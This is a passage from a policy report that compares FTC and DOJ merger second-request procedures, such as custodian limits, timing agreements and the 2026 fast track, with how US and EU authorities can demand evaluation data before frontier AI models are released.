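The FTC could not find a similar limit for data. The number of employees has little to do with the size of a database, and economists need records from different periods in different cases. Staff instead promised to tell the parties how they thought the merger might harm competition and what analyses they might run. The FTC encouraged companies to describe their data, supply samples and propose a narrower request. A company that still found the request too broad could take its objection to senior managers from the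 FTC's competition and economics bureaus, provided it brought the employee who had explained the data to staff.

AI test results and logs are data too, so talks like these would be more useful to a testing body than a limit on custodians.

The FTC also set no deadline for its staff to name the 35 custodians or for the Director to decide on a larger number, requiring only that both act promptly. Majoras argued that fixed deadlines would encourage strategic behaviour and lead to disputes over procedure that would outweigh any benefit. For instance, a company might supply vague organisation charts and then insist that the staff's time had started to run.

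The objection has some force, but the arrangement was lopsided because only the company had a deadline. It had seven business days to supply its job descriptions, and its merger stayed on hold until the staff chose. Instead of giving the staff a deadline, the FTC only required an experienced merger lawyer to take part in every negotiation, so that someone present had the authority to agree to changes.

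### The DOJ's version

The DOJ had already begun an initiative in 2001 that urged staff to resolve more cases in the first 30 days and to write narrower requests. According to the DOJ's *Background Information on the 2006 Amendments to the Merger Review Process Initiative* (2006), second-request investigations that ended without a lawsuit averaged about 248 days before the initiative and 134 days by fiscal 2005. But the cost of answering a request in full had kept rising because each custodian was storing far more email.

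In December 2006 the DOJ therefore offered companies an optional "Process & Timing Agreement" with a usual limit of 30 custodians. It made the offer because few cases went to trial. From fiscal 1999 to 2005 it had issued second requests in 248 investigations, filed 55 complaints and gone to trial four times. If staff collect enough evidence for a trial in every case, nearly all of that effort is wasted. The DOJ preferred to decide with less evidence and gather the rest if it sued.

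| | FTC, February 2006 | DOJ, December 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limit per party | 35 custodians | 30, plus up to five more during the investigation |
| Who could allow a longer list | Director of the Bureau of Competition | Chief of the section handling the case |
| Timing of production | 30 days before certification, or an agreed schedule | An agreed schedule |
| Discovery if the agency sued | At least 60 days, unless staff accepted less | Enough time, generally four to six months |
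| Deadline for staff to name custodians | None | Five business days |

The DOJ's *Merger Review Process Initiative* (2006) gives the five-day deadline, which ran from the day the companies met the DOJ's conditions. The DOJ evidently expected a deadline for its own staff to cause less trouble than the FTC feared. But it kept other exceptions, including one that let staff withhold the offer altogether in a complex case if a senior official approved.

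If staff added a custodian late in the investigation, the company had 15 business days to produce that person's files. Adding a custodian did not delay certification, but each day the company was late moved the remaining dates in the agreement back a day. The DOJ and the companies could therefore agree by contract to an ordinary pause, which the HSR Act does not provide.

The DOJ also changed its model request for all companies, including those that declined the agreement. The new version normally covered two years of documents and three years of data, although the FTC had thought a default period for data would not work. Companies that complied within 90 days would generally not have to search their files a second time. They could preserve a selection of backup tapes instead of searching them all, and leave some correspondence with their lawyers off the privilege log.

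A law firm's comparison on Mondaq said the DOJ's offer benefited companies by letting them certify after a limited production. Previously, a company that had gone through a quick look might still have had to answer the full request first. But the firm warned that companies expecting a lawsuit, and willing to fight it, might spend more time and money on the extended discovery than on a broad second request. The offers therefore suited companies that expected to be cleared or to settle better than those preparing for trial.

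### What the FTC found in 2015

By 2014 few companies seemed to be using the FTC's offer, so the agency set up another task force to find out what had happened. It sent a questionnaire to the staff who had handled each merger investigation from fiscal 2006 to 2013, asking about the timing, the outcome, the size of the deal and the companies' response. The results covered 162 investigations, 17 to 27 from each year.

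The FTC reported in 2015 that parties rarely accepted all six conditions. Anecdotal evidence suggested that the 60 days of discovery worried them most. They objected less to giving the FTC time before a lawsuit, and frequently promised to wait a further 30 days, which gave staff about as much extra time as early production would have.

Nevertheless, almost 72% of companies searched fewer custodians than the limit of 35. Both parties did so in 62% of investigations, and at least one did in 81%. Some of the others may have searched exactly 35, so the share that stayed within the limit could be a little higher than 72%.

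In slightly under half of the second requests, staff asked for material more than two years old, though only under isolated specifications. Sometimes they needed to see what the market had looked like before a competitor entered or left, or before an important contract. In other cases they were interested in an old patent dispute or a product that took years to test. They also asked for older material when it was easy for the company to provide, such as figures it already had to report to another agency.

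That result probably overstates the share of requests that departed from the two-year presumption, because the FTC counted requests for both documents and data, and the presumption had never applied to data.

The FTC concluded that the average length of an investigation, 7.4 months, had not materially changed. It gave no figures for the partial privilege log or the backup tapes, and it did not measure cost, although reducing cost had been a central aim. In 2007, the Antitrust Modernization Commission had urged both agencies to record systematically what second requests cost the companies.

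### Whether the number 35 made a difference

The FTC suggested that the 35-custodian limit had worked as a "mental anchor", an early number in a negotiation that pulls later offers towards it even if nobody has to accept it. Companies often cited the limit without mentioning its conditions. Staff typically replied that it was a suggestion and not a requirement, and the bargaining continued.

If this is right, the limit worked even though few companies formally used it. It would also help explain why so few did, since a company that could get a list of 30 by arguing had no reason to promise the FTC 60 days of discovery in exchange for a list of 35.

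The timing gives the explanation some support. The DOJ wrote in December 2006 that the number of custodians most complying companies searched had stayed fairly constant for several years. So custodian lists, at least at the DOJ, were not already getting much shorter before the agencies published their limits.

But an anchor doesn't explain the size of the drop very well. If staff had wanted about 90 custodians and the company had offered 35, the two sides would probably have settled somewhere in between, yet most companies ended up below 35. Staff may have started from a much lower number than the earlier survey suggests, or they may have had other reasons to accept short lists. Each mailbox held much more email by then, so staff might have learned as much from 25 people as they once did from 60, and they had to read all of it themselves. Data on individual cases could show whether lists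 clustered just under 35, which would point to the published limit, but the FTC published only averages and percentages.

There was also no control group, because both agencies announced limits in the same year and no set of second requests continued under the old rules. The FTC had no comparable figures of its own from before 2006, so it had to rely on the median of 94 from the American Bar Association's survey of just 23 second requests, some of them from the DOJ.

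The FTC's own staff supplied the answers, in some cases years after the investigation. They could look up the number of custodians, so those figures are probably accurate. Their account of how companies used the number in negotiations is weaker evidence, because it depends on memory and concerns their own conduct. Fiscal 2006 also began more than four months before the reforms took effect, so some of the 27 investigations from that year probably followed the old practice.

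A small survey of lawyers offers an independent check. Peter Boberg and Andrew Dick, two economic consultants, reported the results in The Threshold (2014), a bar association newsletter. The survey went to about 400 lawyers and drew responses on 17 second requests from 2011 to 2013, 11 of them from the DOJ. The median number of custodians was 26, with a range of eight to 171.

These figures came from the companies' side, so FTC staff probably did not imagine the drop. But the survey drew very few responses, and six of the 17 companies never certified compliance. Some of those six may have searched few people's files because their cases ended early. The survey also does not show why the lists had become shorter, and it included cases from an agency with its own published limit.

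### Cost and delay after the reforms

Despite the shorter lists, the median cost of a second request rose from $3.3 million in the earlier survey to $4.3 million in Boberg and Dick's. Consumer prices rose by roughly a fifth between 2004 and 2012, which would account for about two-thirds of the increase. Even after inflation, companies were paying at least as much while searching the files of fewer than a third as many people.

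Each person whose files were searched (a "custodian") had more of them. The typical company loaded the equivalent of 4.8 million pages of email and other electronic files into its review software, up from about 1.1 million a decade earlier. The average cost per custodian was about $151,000, compared with about $35,000 if the earlier survey's median cost is divided by its median number of custodians.

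The reforms may still have prevented a much larger bill. At $151,000 each, 94 custodians would have cost more than $14 million. That estimate is too high, because the average includes expenses, such as economists' fees, that don't depend on the number of custodians. But the companies would certainly have paid more if their lists had stayed as long as before.

The limits on backup tapes seem to have achieved less. All 17 respondents said they had to search backup and storage archives, which the reforms should have made unusual. The Threshold article describes the progress on costs as isolated or uneven.

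Joe Sims, Robert Jones and Hugh Hollman had reached a gloomier view in 2009, in "Merger Process Reform: A Sisyphean Journey?" The FTC cites two of their findings. Their own investigations after 2006 still took seven months on average, and some took much longer. About a quarter of the second requests they examined covered documents more than two years old, and some items went back three to six years.

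Sims, a long-standing critic of the process, wrote in *Appraising DOJ's New Initiative for Pre-Merger Review* (2002) that lawyers and businesses had accused the agencies of misusing their powers for as long as the HSR rules had existed. But the FTC's results agree with the article's on the length of investigations, and the FTC found even more requests that reached back more than two years, partly because it counted data.

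Gotts and Rill (2009) were much more positive in *Reflections on Bush Administration M&A Antitrust Enforcement and Beyond*, citing "impressive improvements" in merger review. Their review covered eight years, including the DOJ's earlier initiative. The large reduction in the length of DOJ investigations came before the 2006 changes, so a favourable view of the whole period is compatible with disappointment about the later reforms.

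McDavid and Krauss had warned in March 2006 that the FTC's changes would work only if staff did not regularly seek exceptions. Staff could make exceptions to the two-year period without permission, and these were fairly common. They needed the Director's approval to exceed the limit on custodians, and in most cases the custodian lists stayed short. The difference may have more to do with the work of complying than with who gave permission, since one old contract is much easier to produce than another employee's mailbox.

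The reason investigations did not get shorter is less clear. Growth in email probably offset much of the time companies saved by searching fewer people's files, and limiting the number of custodians does not shorten settlement talks or the extra 30 days companies commonly promised.

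## Reviews that end before full compliance

The 2006 limits made a full response smaller, but companies still had to finish it before the second waiting period could start. In a quick look, the agency first studies a small set of decisive material, then tells the companies by an agreed date whether it still needs the rest.

### How a quick look works

The FTC also encouraged quick looks in the announcement that introduced the 35-custodian limit. In Majoras's example, a company would quickly produce its chief strategy officer's documents and its bid data. In exchange, FTC staff would promise to analyse them in about three weeks and then tell the company where the investigation stood. The FTC set no standard terms, so each company had to negotiate them with the staff.

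Suppose two makers of hospital beds plan to merge, and the staff suspect that they are each other's closest rivals. Bid records would show how often the two competed for the same hospital's business. If they hardly ever did, the staff might close the case without reading the companies' emails. If they competed constantly, the staff would need the rest of the response to judge how much that mattered. A quick look can therefore clear a merger fairly easily, but it seldom gives an agency enough evidence to block one.

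According to the law firm WilmerHale's *A Faster Track to Merger Clearance?* (2026), the DOJ has used quick looks when its concern was borderline, when the case depended on one clearly defined issue, or when the companies might solve the problem by changing the deal. The investigating staff largely decided whether to offer one.

The DOJ had some reason to think that focusing on a few issues saved time. In a 2001 initiative, it told staff to identify the critical questions early. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Streamlines Merger Review Process* (2007) reports that the DOJ credited the initiative with cutting the average merger investigation from 93 days to 57. That average includes investigations that never reached a second request, so part of the drop may have come from resolving more cases in the first month.

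### The 2018 promises and the longer reviews that followed

In *It Takes Two*, a 2018 speech at Georgetown University, Makan Delrahim, then head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, said that significant merger reviews took an average of 10.8 months in 2017, up from 7.1 in 2013. (He called this a 65% increase, but an increase from 7.1 to 10.8 is 52%.) He said the DOJ would aim to resolve most investigations within six months of filing if the companies cooperated.

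To meet that goal, the DOJ would generally ask each party to search the files of only 20 custodians. It would take no more than 12 depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath, and would decide within 60 days after the parties certified compliance. A senior official could authorise more in a given case. The companies would have to produce their documents and data earlier and accept a longer period of discovery if the DOJ sued.

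The Justice Department's *Model Timing Agreement* (2018) turned these targets into contract terms that November, allowing 12 depositions per party and up to five extra custodians. The accompanying *Frequently Asked Questions* (2018) called timing agreements a "negotiated deviation" from the HSR Act. The faster process still gave the DOJ 60 days, twice the statutory 30.

The initial waiting period takes 30 of the roughly 182 days in six months and the DOJ's decision takes 60, which leaves about 92 for the response to the second request. Companies that used software to sort their documents had to deliver most of the documents 30 days before certifying compliance, or about two months after the second request. On the assumptions used earlier, 50 reviewers could read 20 custodians' documents in four weeks, so the six-month goal was feasible for companies that settled their custodian lists quickly.

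Reviews nevertheless kept getting longer after 2018, as Akin Gump points out. The 60-day target lasted less than two years. In September 2020, before the Biden administration took office, the DOJ raised it to 90 days because of COVID-19, according to an archived list of its model documents.

Under the new administration, both agencies moved further from short reviews. The FTC (2021) announced in September that its second requests might also cover a merger's effects on workers and across several markets, and the role of investment firms. Staff would not consider narrowing a request until the company had identified the relevant employees and explained how it kept its data. The FTC also withdrew the partial privilege log it had introduced in 2006, because staff could not use it to check whether a company was withholding documents properly.

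The FTC argued that unduly narrow reviews may have created blind spots and let unlawful mergers through. The same argument applies to quick looks, because staff who choose the decisive question at the start may never see evidence of a different problem. Testers of an AI model would run the same risk if they checked only for the danger they already suspected.

The DOJ stopped publishing its model timing agreement. An internal version, Justice Department (2022), kept the 20 custodians and the 90 days, and required companies to seek at least 150 days of discovery if the DOJ sued. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reports that in practice the DOJ asked for more, seeking promises not to close for 180 days after compliance, and very rarely agreed to shorten a review.

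In August 2021, UnitedHealth and Change Healthcare, a health technology company, promised not to close their deal until 120 days after complying with the second request, according to PYMNTS. They also agreed not to certify compliance before 15 September. Unless the DOJ finished its review early, they could not close until mid-January, more than nine months after receiving the request.

Longer promises of this kind delay closings directly, but they don't explain the whole increase. Delrahim had already blamed growing volumes of data, coordination with foreign authorities, and the DOJ's practice of settling a case only after it had approved a buyer for any business the companies had to sell.

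### The DOJ's procedure of July 2026

On 23 July 2026 the Justice Department announced targeted second requests, calling them a "return to historical practice". The same day, it published a new model timing agreement with an optional fast track called Expedited Consideration. WilmerHale says this is the first time since the second Bush administration that the department has let companies choose a defined fast track.

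Under the model agreement (Justice Department, 2026), the DOJ decides "in its sole discretion" which issues could determine the outcome. An attachment lists which custodians' files each company must search first and which specifications it must answer first. The model agreement doesn't set a usual number of custodians or specifications. Each company describes its databases and negotiates with the DOJ over which data to include.

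Before producing anything, each company must explain in writing how it will search. The search covers the files of each custodian and of the custodian's assistants and predecessors, as well as central files and databases. The company then sends the material in batches. It can submit a simplified log of the documents it withholds as privileged at this stage, but the DOJ may demand full details on up to 5% of the entries.

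When a company has finished producing the priority material, the official supervising its response must certify that the material is complete. The law firm Goodwin's *DOJ Announces New Fast-Track Option for Merger Reviews* (2026) notes that companies previously had to certify completeness only for the full response. The DOJ's deadlines run from the day it receives the slower company's notice.

Within 21 days of that date, the companies meet the leaders of the Antitrust Division. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says such meetings have tended to come at the end of full compliance. Within another 14 days, the DOJ must tell the companies which of three things it will do:

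- close the investigation, or end the waiting period early
- narrow the second request or the investigation
- continue with the second request unchanged.

The DOJ therefore has at most 35 days, unless both sides agree in writing to change the schedule. It again has sole discretion to choose among the three outcomes, so it can demand full compliance however good the priority material was. The companies can also end the fast track immediately by certifying that they have complied with the whole second request.

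If the DOJ does nothing for 35 days on the fast track, the companies still cannot close, because they have not complied with the second request. They could close if the DOJ did nothing by the end of the second waiting period. The model provides no penalty if the DOJ answers late.

It also sets no date by which the companies must finish the priority material. A long list of custodians postpones the DOJ's own deadlines, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) points out, so companies that want a quick answer have to negotiate the list.

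### What the companies give up

Companies that want the fast track must sign the whole timing agreement, which matters mainly if the DOJ decides to continue its investigation. They agree not to close the merger until 60 days after the last of them certifies compliance. The 60-day figure, restored from 2018, is 30 days longer than the statute usually requires. They must also give the DOJ 14 days' written notice before closing.

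The extra 30 days are purely contractual. The FTC explains that a timing agreement does not change when the HSR waiting period expires. A company that closed on the fortieth day would break its promise to the DOJ but would not violate the HSR Act's waiting requirement.

The companies promise that if the DOJ sues, they will not close until the tenth day after a court enters judgment, and then only if the court has not prohibited the deal, so the DOJ does not have to ask for a preliminary injunction. By contract, the companies agree to something like the automatic stay that Congress dropped in 1976.

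This is a substantial concession, because companies can no longer certify early to force a quick decision. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Revives Expedited Second Request Review* (2026), negotiations over timing agreements had become so burdensome that more companies were complying without signing one. The DOJ gets its extra time only from companies that sign, so it had its own reason to offer something attractive.

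The companies also promise not to argue in court that the DOJ should get less time for discovery because its investigation was long, though they no longer have to request 150 days for discovery. They can now cite documents they have not yet produced without triggering a special demand that might delay the deal.

Steptoe notes that the new model drops the usual limits of 20 custodians and 12 depositions and leaves both numbers to negotiation. Custodian lists often exceeded 20 anyway. But if the FTC was right that its published limit of 35 custodians led negotiators to agree on fewer, companies have lost a useful number to cite.

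### How much time and money an early answer saves

The table uses the ordinary merger from the earlier example, in which the second request arrived on day 30 and the companies took 105 days to answer it. Suppose they could finish the priority material in the first 45 of those days, and the DOJ used all of its 35 days. The table keeps the full response at 105 days of work, although the agreement's early deadlines for documents and data could lengthen it.

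| Course of the review | DOJ's early answer | Full compliance | Wait ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timing agreement | None | Day 135 | Day 165 |
| Timing agreement without the fast track | None | Day 135 | Day 195 |
| Fast track, DOJ ends the review | Day 110 | Not needed | Day 110 |
| Fast track, DOJ continues, companies kept working | Day 110 | Day 135 | Day 195 |
| Fast track, DOJ continues, companies had paused | Day 110 | Day 170 | Day 230 |

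A successful fast track shortens the wait by 55 days compared with signing no agreement. A failed one lengthens it by 30 days if the companies kept working on the full response, or by 65 if they stopped to wait for the answer. On these numbers, the fast track shortens the expected wait only if the chance of an early end is above about 35% for companies that keep working, or 54% for those that pause.

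The fast track compares better if the companies would have signed a timing agreement anyway, as Goodwin says most do. They would then have waited until day 195 regardless, so trying the fast track doesn't delay them if they keep working in the meantime.

It may not save them much money, however. By day 110, companies that kept working would have done 80 of the 105 days of work. If the cost is spread evenly, ending the review then would save them less than a quarter of it. Companies that paused would save more than half, but they risk the extra five weeks of delay. Delay is expensive, so many will probably keep working, as Davis Polk (2026) and Akin Gump both expect. Akin Gump also says it is unclear how much effort the procedure will save.

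The fast track suits a merger with one well-defined problem that can be resolved with a few files. If the DOJ's concerns span many products, the priority list may cover most of the second request, so the companies would do nearly all the work before getting an early answer.

### Whether the new approach works

Akin Gump's averages for the first half of 2026, 8.0 months at the DOJ and 10.4 at the FTC, look encouraging, but all of those investigations ended before the DOJ announced its procedure in July. The firm suggests that the DOJ may already have been applying parts of it. That is possible, but the number of cases affected can't be determined from the averages. The end of the Biden-era backlog and a greater willingness to settle could also explain the improvement.

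The FTC's record complicates the argument. The agency has no formal fast track but has recently used quick looks in some deals, and Akin Gump thinks they may be an important reason for its shorter reviews. But the firm also found that the FTC's timelines stayed relatively stable under the second Trump administration, while the DOJ's fell sharply. The FTC may have had harder cases or used too few quick looks to change the average.

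Data on the fast track will be hard to interpret at first because successful reviews will finish first. If companies had filed on 23 July and followed the schedule in the table, a successful review would end on 10 November 2026 and an unsuccessful one in February or March 2027. Companies are also more likely to choose the fast track for mergers that would have cleared quickly anyway. A fair test would therefore compare the average review time for all second requests before and after July 2026, including those in which the DOJ went on to demand full compliance.

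Outsiders may struggle to make that comparison because Akin Gump expects that quick looks could leave less of a public record than full investigations. Delrahim promised in 2018 that the DOJ would periodically publish the average length of its second-request investigations. If the DOJ did so regularly and listed fast-track cases separately, outsiders could see how often companies get an early answer and how long the others wait.

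## What AI testing bodies can ask for before a release today

No US testing body can pause a release by asking for more data. Federal law sets no waiting period for AI models, so such a request has no clock to stop. In June 2026 the government began setting up a voluntary scheme for early access to the most capable models, and later that month it restricted two companies' models by other means.

### Executive Order 14409

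President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It deals with models that have advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Agencies must build classified tests of these capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is not covered unless it also reaches the cyber threshold.

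That threshold is classified too, and officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A developer unsure whether an unfinished model qualifies can ask the government.

Under the voluntary framework in section 3 of the order, developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. The order doesn't mention public release here, and it sets no interval between the partners' access and everyone else's, although news reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

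The 30 days are counted back from a date the developer chooses. For a model due to go to partners on 1 October, giving the government access on 1 September leaves testers 30 days, and waiting until 21 September leaves them ten. A developer that shares its model late can still keep its release date, whereas filing late under the HSR Act delays the merger's closing. The order sets no minimum period of access, so ten days would comply.

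An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days. Trump was expected to sign it in late May but rejected it after the AI industry objected that a longer review would slow product releases, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, from EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. EDUCAUSE says the 90 days would have come before public release. If that is right, testers may have lost slightly less than 60 days, since partners would normally get a model before the public does.

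Section 3 contains no rule on requests for more information and no way to extend the 30 days. If testers asked for more evaluation data on day 25, the developer could refuse, or release the model on schedule and answer afterwards. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face "more probing questions" about a model's design, training data and earlier safety test results. It also warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks.

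Trump could not easily have imposed a mandatory hold by executive order. Under Section 3, the order cannot be read to authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance, and Just Security, a law and policy website, argues that the administration would have needed an existing or new statute to require it. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue to make the government keep to its 30 days.

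### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials went through it the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

The White House said nothing publicly about the framework's contents. It planned to give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It had still not published the framework by 10 September, when CBS News covered it again, or by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the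 Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology.

Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, meaning those that developers do not release for download. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, only some employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Various administration officials take part in the review, so no single office is in charge.

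Officials also encouraged companies to share models that are as close as possible to the version they will release. This makes the tests more relevant, because a developer may change a model's behaviour and safeguards late in development. It also means testers find problems when the developer has the least time left to fix them or answer questions.

None of these reports describes a procedure for asking for more data. The framework may still contain one, since the companies have seen more of it than reporters have. Even if it does, a developer that joined voluntarily could presumably leave, unless it had signed a contract like the timing agreements merging companies sign.

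### Who does the testing

The NSA runs the classified side. Its director helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside the process to catch mistakes.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI, is responsible for the unclassified tests. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's page on the centre, it concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, a wider range than the order covers. By June 2026, CAISSI's voluntary testing agreements covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute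 CSIS.

Section 3 of the order only requires the agencies in charge to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. It does not name the centre. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A developer that CAISSI asks for more data may therefore struggle to tell whether the request comes from the centre's technical staff or from the White House.

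### The restraints of June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted two models without invoking it. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, which has the same underlying capabilities but fewer safeguards, to selected users. On 12 June, the government sent the company an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

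Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the government cited national security authorities and that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said the letter gave no specifics and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company also said the technique exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could find too. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence.

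Testing before release had not prevented any of this. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total working with Anthropic to attack Fable's safeguards. The government later learned of a jailbreak and acted on it, but even a long hold might not have revealed that jailbreak.

The restriction lasted 18 days. In its second week, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company promised to give the government its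 frontier models to test before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but gave them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes OpenAI's statement that the government had asked for the limited start. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had planned to open the models to everyone that day. By 8 July the government had agreed to a broad launch, and OpenAI released the models on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

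The delay in this case rested only on a request, which OpenAI agreed to. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company also said it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". The delay came after the partners got access and before the public release, a stage for which the executive order has no rule.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
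|---|---|---|
| Stage | After release | Between partner access and public release |
| Legal basis | Export control directive | Government request |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |
| What ended it | Commerce lifted the controls after new safeguards | Government agreed to a broad launch |

The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group that strongly opposes the administration, argues that these actions amount to a licensing system voluntary "in name only". OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and a company in that position might well doubt that it was free to refuse. But one directive and one request barely amount to a system, and companies have kept releasing models since. In July, for example, Google said it had let the government see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini reports.

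The government did not publish a list of the evidence it needed or a deadline for its decision in either case. Anthropic and OpenAI had to wait until officials were satisfied, whereas merging companies that have answered a second request know when their wait should end. Informal restraints can therefore give a testing body more power over the release date than a second request would, with fewer rules about how to use that power.

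### Powers to demand data elsewhere

Other laws and proposals give officials firmer rights to information, but they generally don't tie those rights to the release date. The table compares the executive order with the European Union's AI Act, a bill in Congress called the FRONTIER Act, the laws of three US states and a proposal from Anthropic.

| | Waiting period before release | Power to demand more data | Effect of a demand on the release date |
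|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | None | None | None |
| EU AI Act | None | Yes, with fines for refusal | None, but the Commission can separately restrict a model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | None | Yes, over the largest developers | None, but an emergency order can suspend a model |
| California, New York and Illinois | None | Mainly reports fixed in advance | None |
| Anthropic's proposal | None | Mainly public disclosures | None |

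The European Commission's powers are the strongest already in force. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 91 it can require a developer to hand over documents and other information needed to check compliance. Each request must specify the information and set a deadline. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, with access that can extend to the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

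A request under Article 91 does not delay a release. To do that, the Commission would have to use Article 93, which lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. European officials therefore rely on deadlines and fines to get answers, whereas the HSR Act sets no deadline for answering and relies on the companies' wish to close the deal. A fine might not hurry a developer that expects to earn more from an early release than it could lose from the fine.

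The FRONTIER Act would create a similar division in the United States. Representative Jay Obernolte's text of 22 July (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would require a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model, including the results of its own risk assessments, "before, or concurrently with" deploying it. Since the developer could publish the report at the moment of release, nobody in government would need to have read it first.

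The bill's powers to obtain information apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed private assessor and give it access on request to unredacted records, staff and systems. The assessor would report at least every six months, though not necessarily before a release. The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security could see the unredacted reports and supporting material, and could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a major change to a model. A developer that refused the assessor access or failed to obtain an assessment the Under Secretary ordered could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

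To stop a release, the Secretary of Commerce would have to issue an emergency order. The Secretary would first have to determine, at least preliminarily, that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and an unanswered question about the model would not be enough by itself. The bill defines such a risk as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. An assessor that found one would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

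A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the application. If the developer applied on the first day and the Secretary ruled on day 20, the provisional order would lapse by day 27 unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary would also have to state in every order what would end it. The June letter to Anthropic apparently gave no such criteria.

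The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not prevent a repeat of the June directive. If the concern was really a narrow jailbreak, officials could argue that they were acting on a lesser security risk, which the exclusive procedure does not cover.

State laws require less. CSIS compared California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 as they stood in June 2026. All three require developers to assess and reduce the risk of catastrophic harm and to publish a safety framework. RAISE also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. S.B. 315 requires outside evaluation, which legislators in California and New York considered and then dropped. None of the three imposes a waiting period. The FRONTIER Act would override most state requirements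 of this kind.

The developers' own proposals also started with disclosure. Anthropic's Frontier Model Transparency Framework, which CSIS counts among the lightest it examined, would require the largest developers to publish their safety practices. Each of the three leading developers has since proposed a blueprint for federal legislation, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the policy group ARI. In its June statement, Anthropic objected to the directive but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it used a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

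## Should a demand for evaluation data stop the release clock

AI testers in the United States currently have no release clock that a request for data could stop. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might consider requiring tests of some models before release. If Congress required them, or if developers agreed by contract to a fixed hold, someone would have to decide what happens to the hold when testers ask for more evaluation data partway through.

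Several companies and policy groups have proposed how long a government review should last and how it should end, but they give little detail on how to count the days after a demand for data. The comparison with mergers and the worked case are therefore this report's own analysis, as is any argument without a named source.

### The case for stopping it

A developer holds much of the evidence about its model. Outside testers with access can run their own tests, but they can't see what the developer found during training, what its employees noticed while using the model, or how its safeguards changed in the last few weeks. Merger staff who doubt a company's account can call its customers and rivals, but AI testers have fewer people to ask because hardly anyone outside the developer has used an unreleased model.

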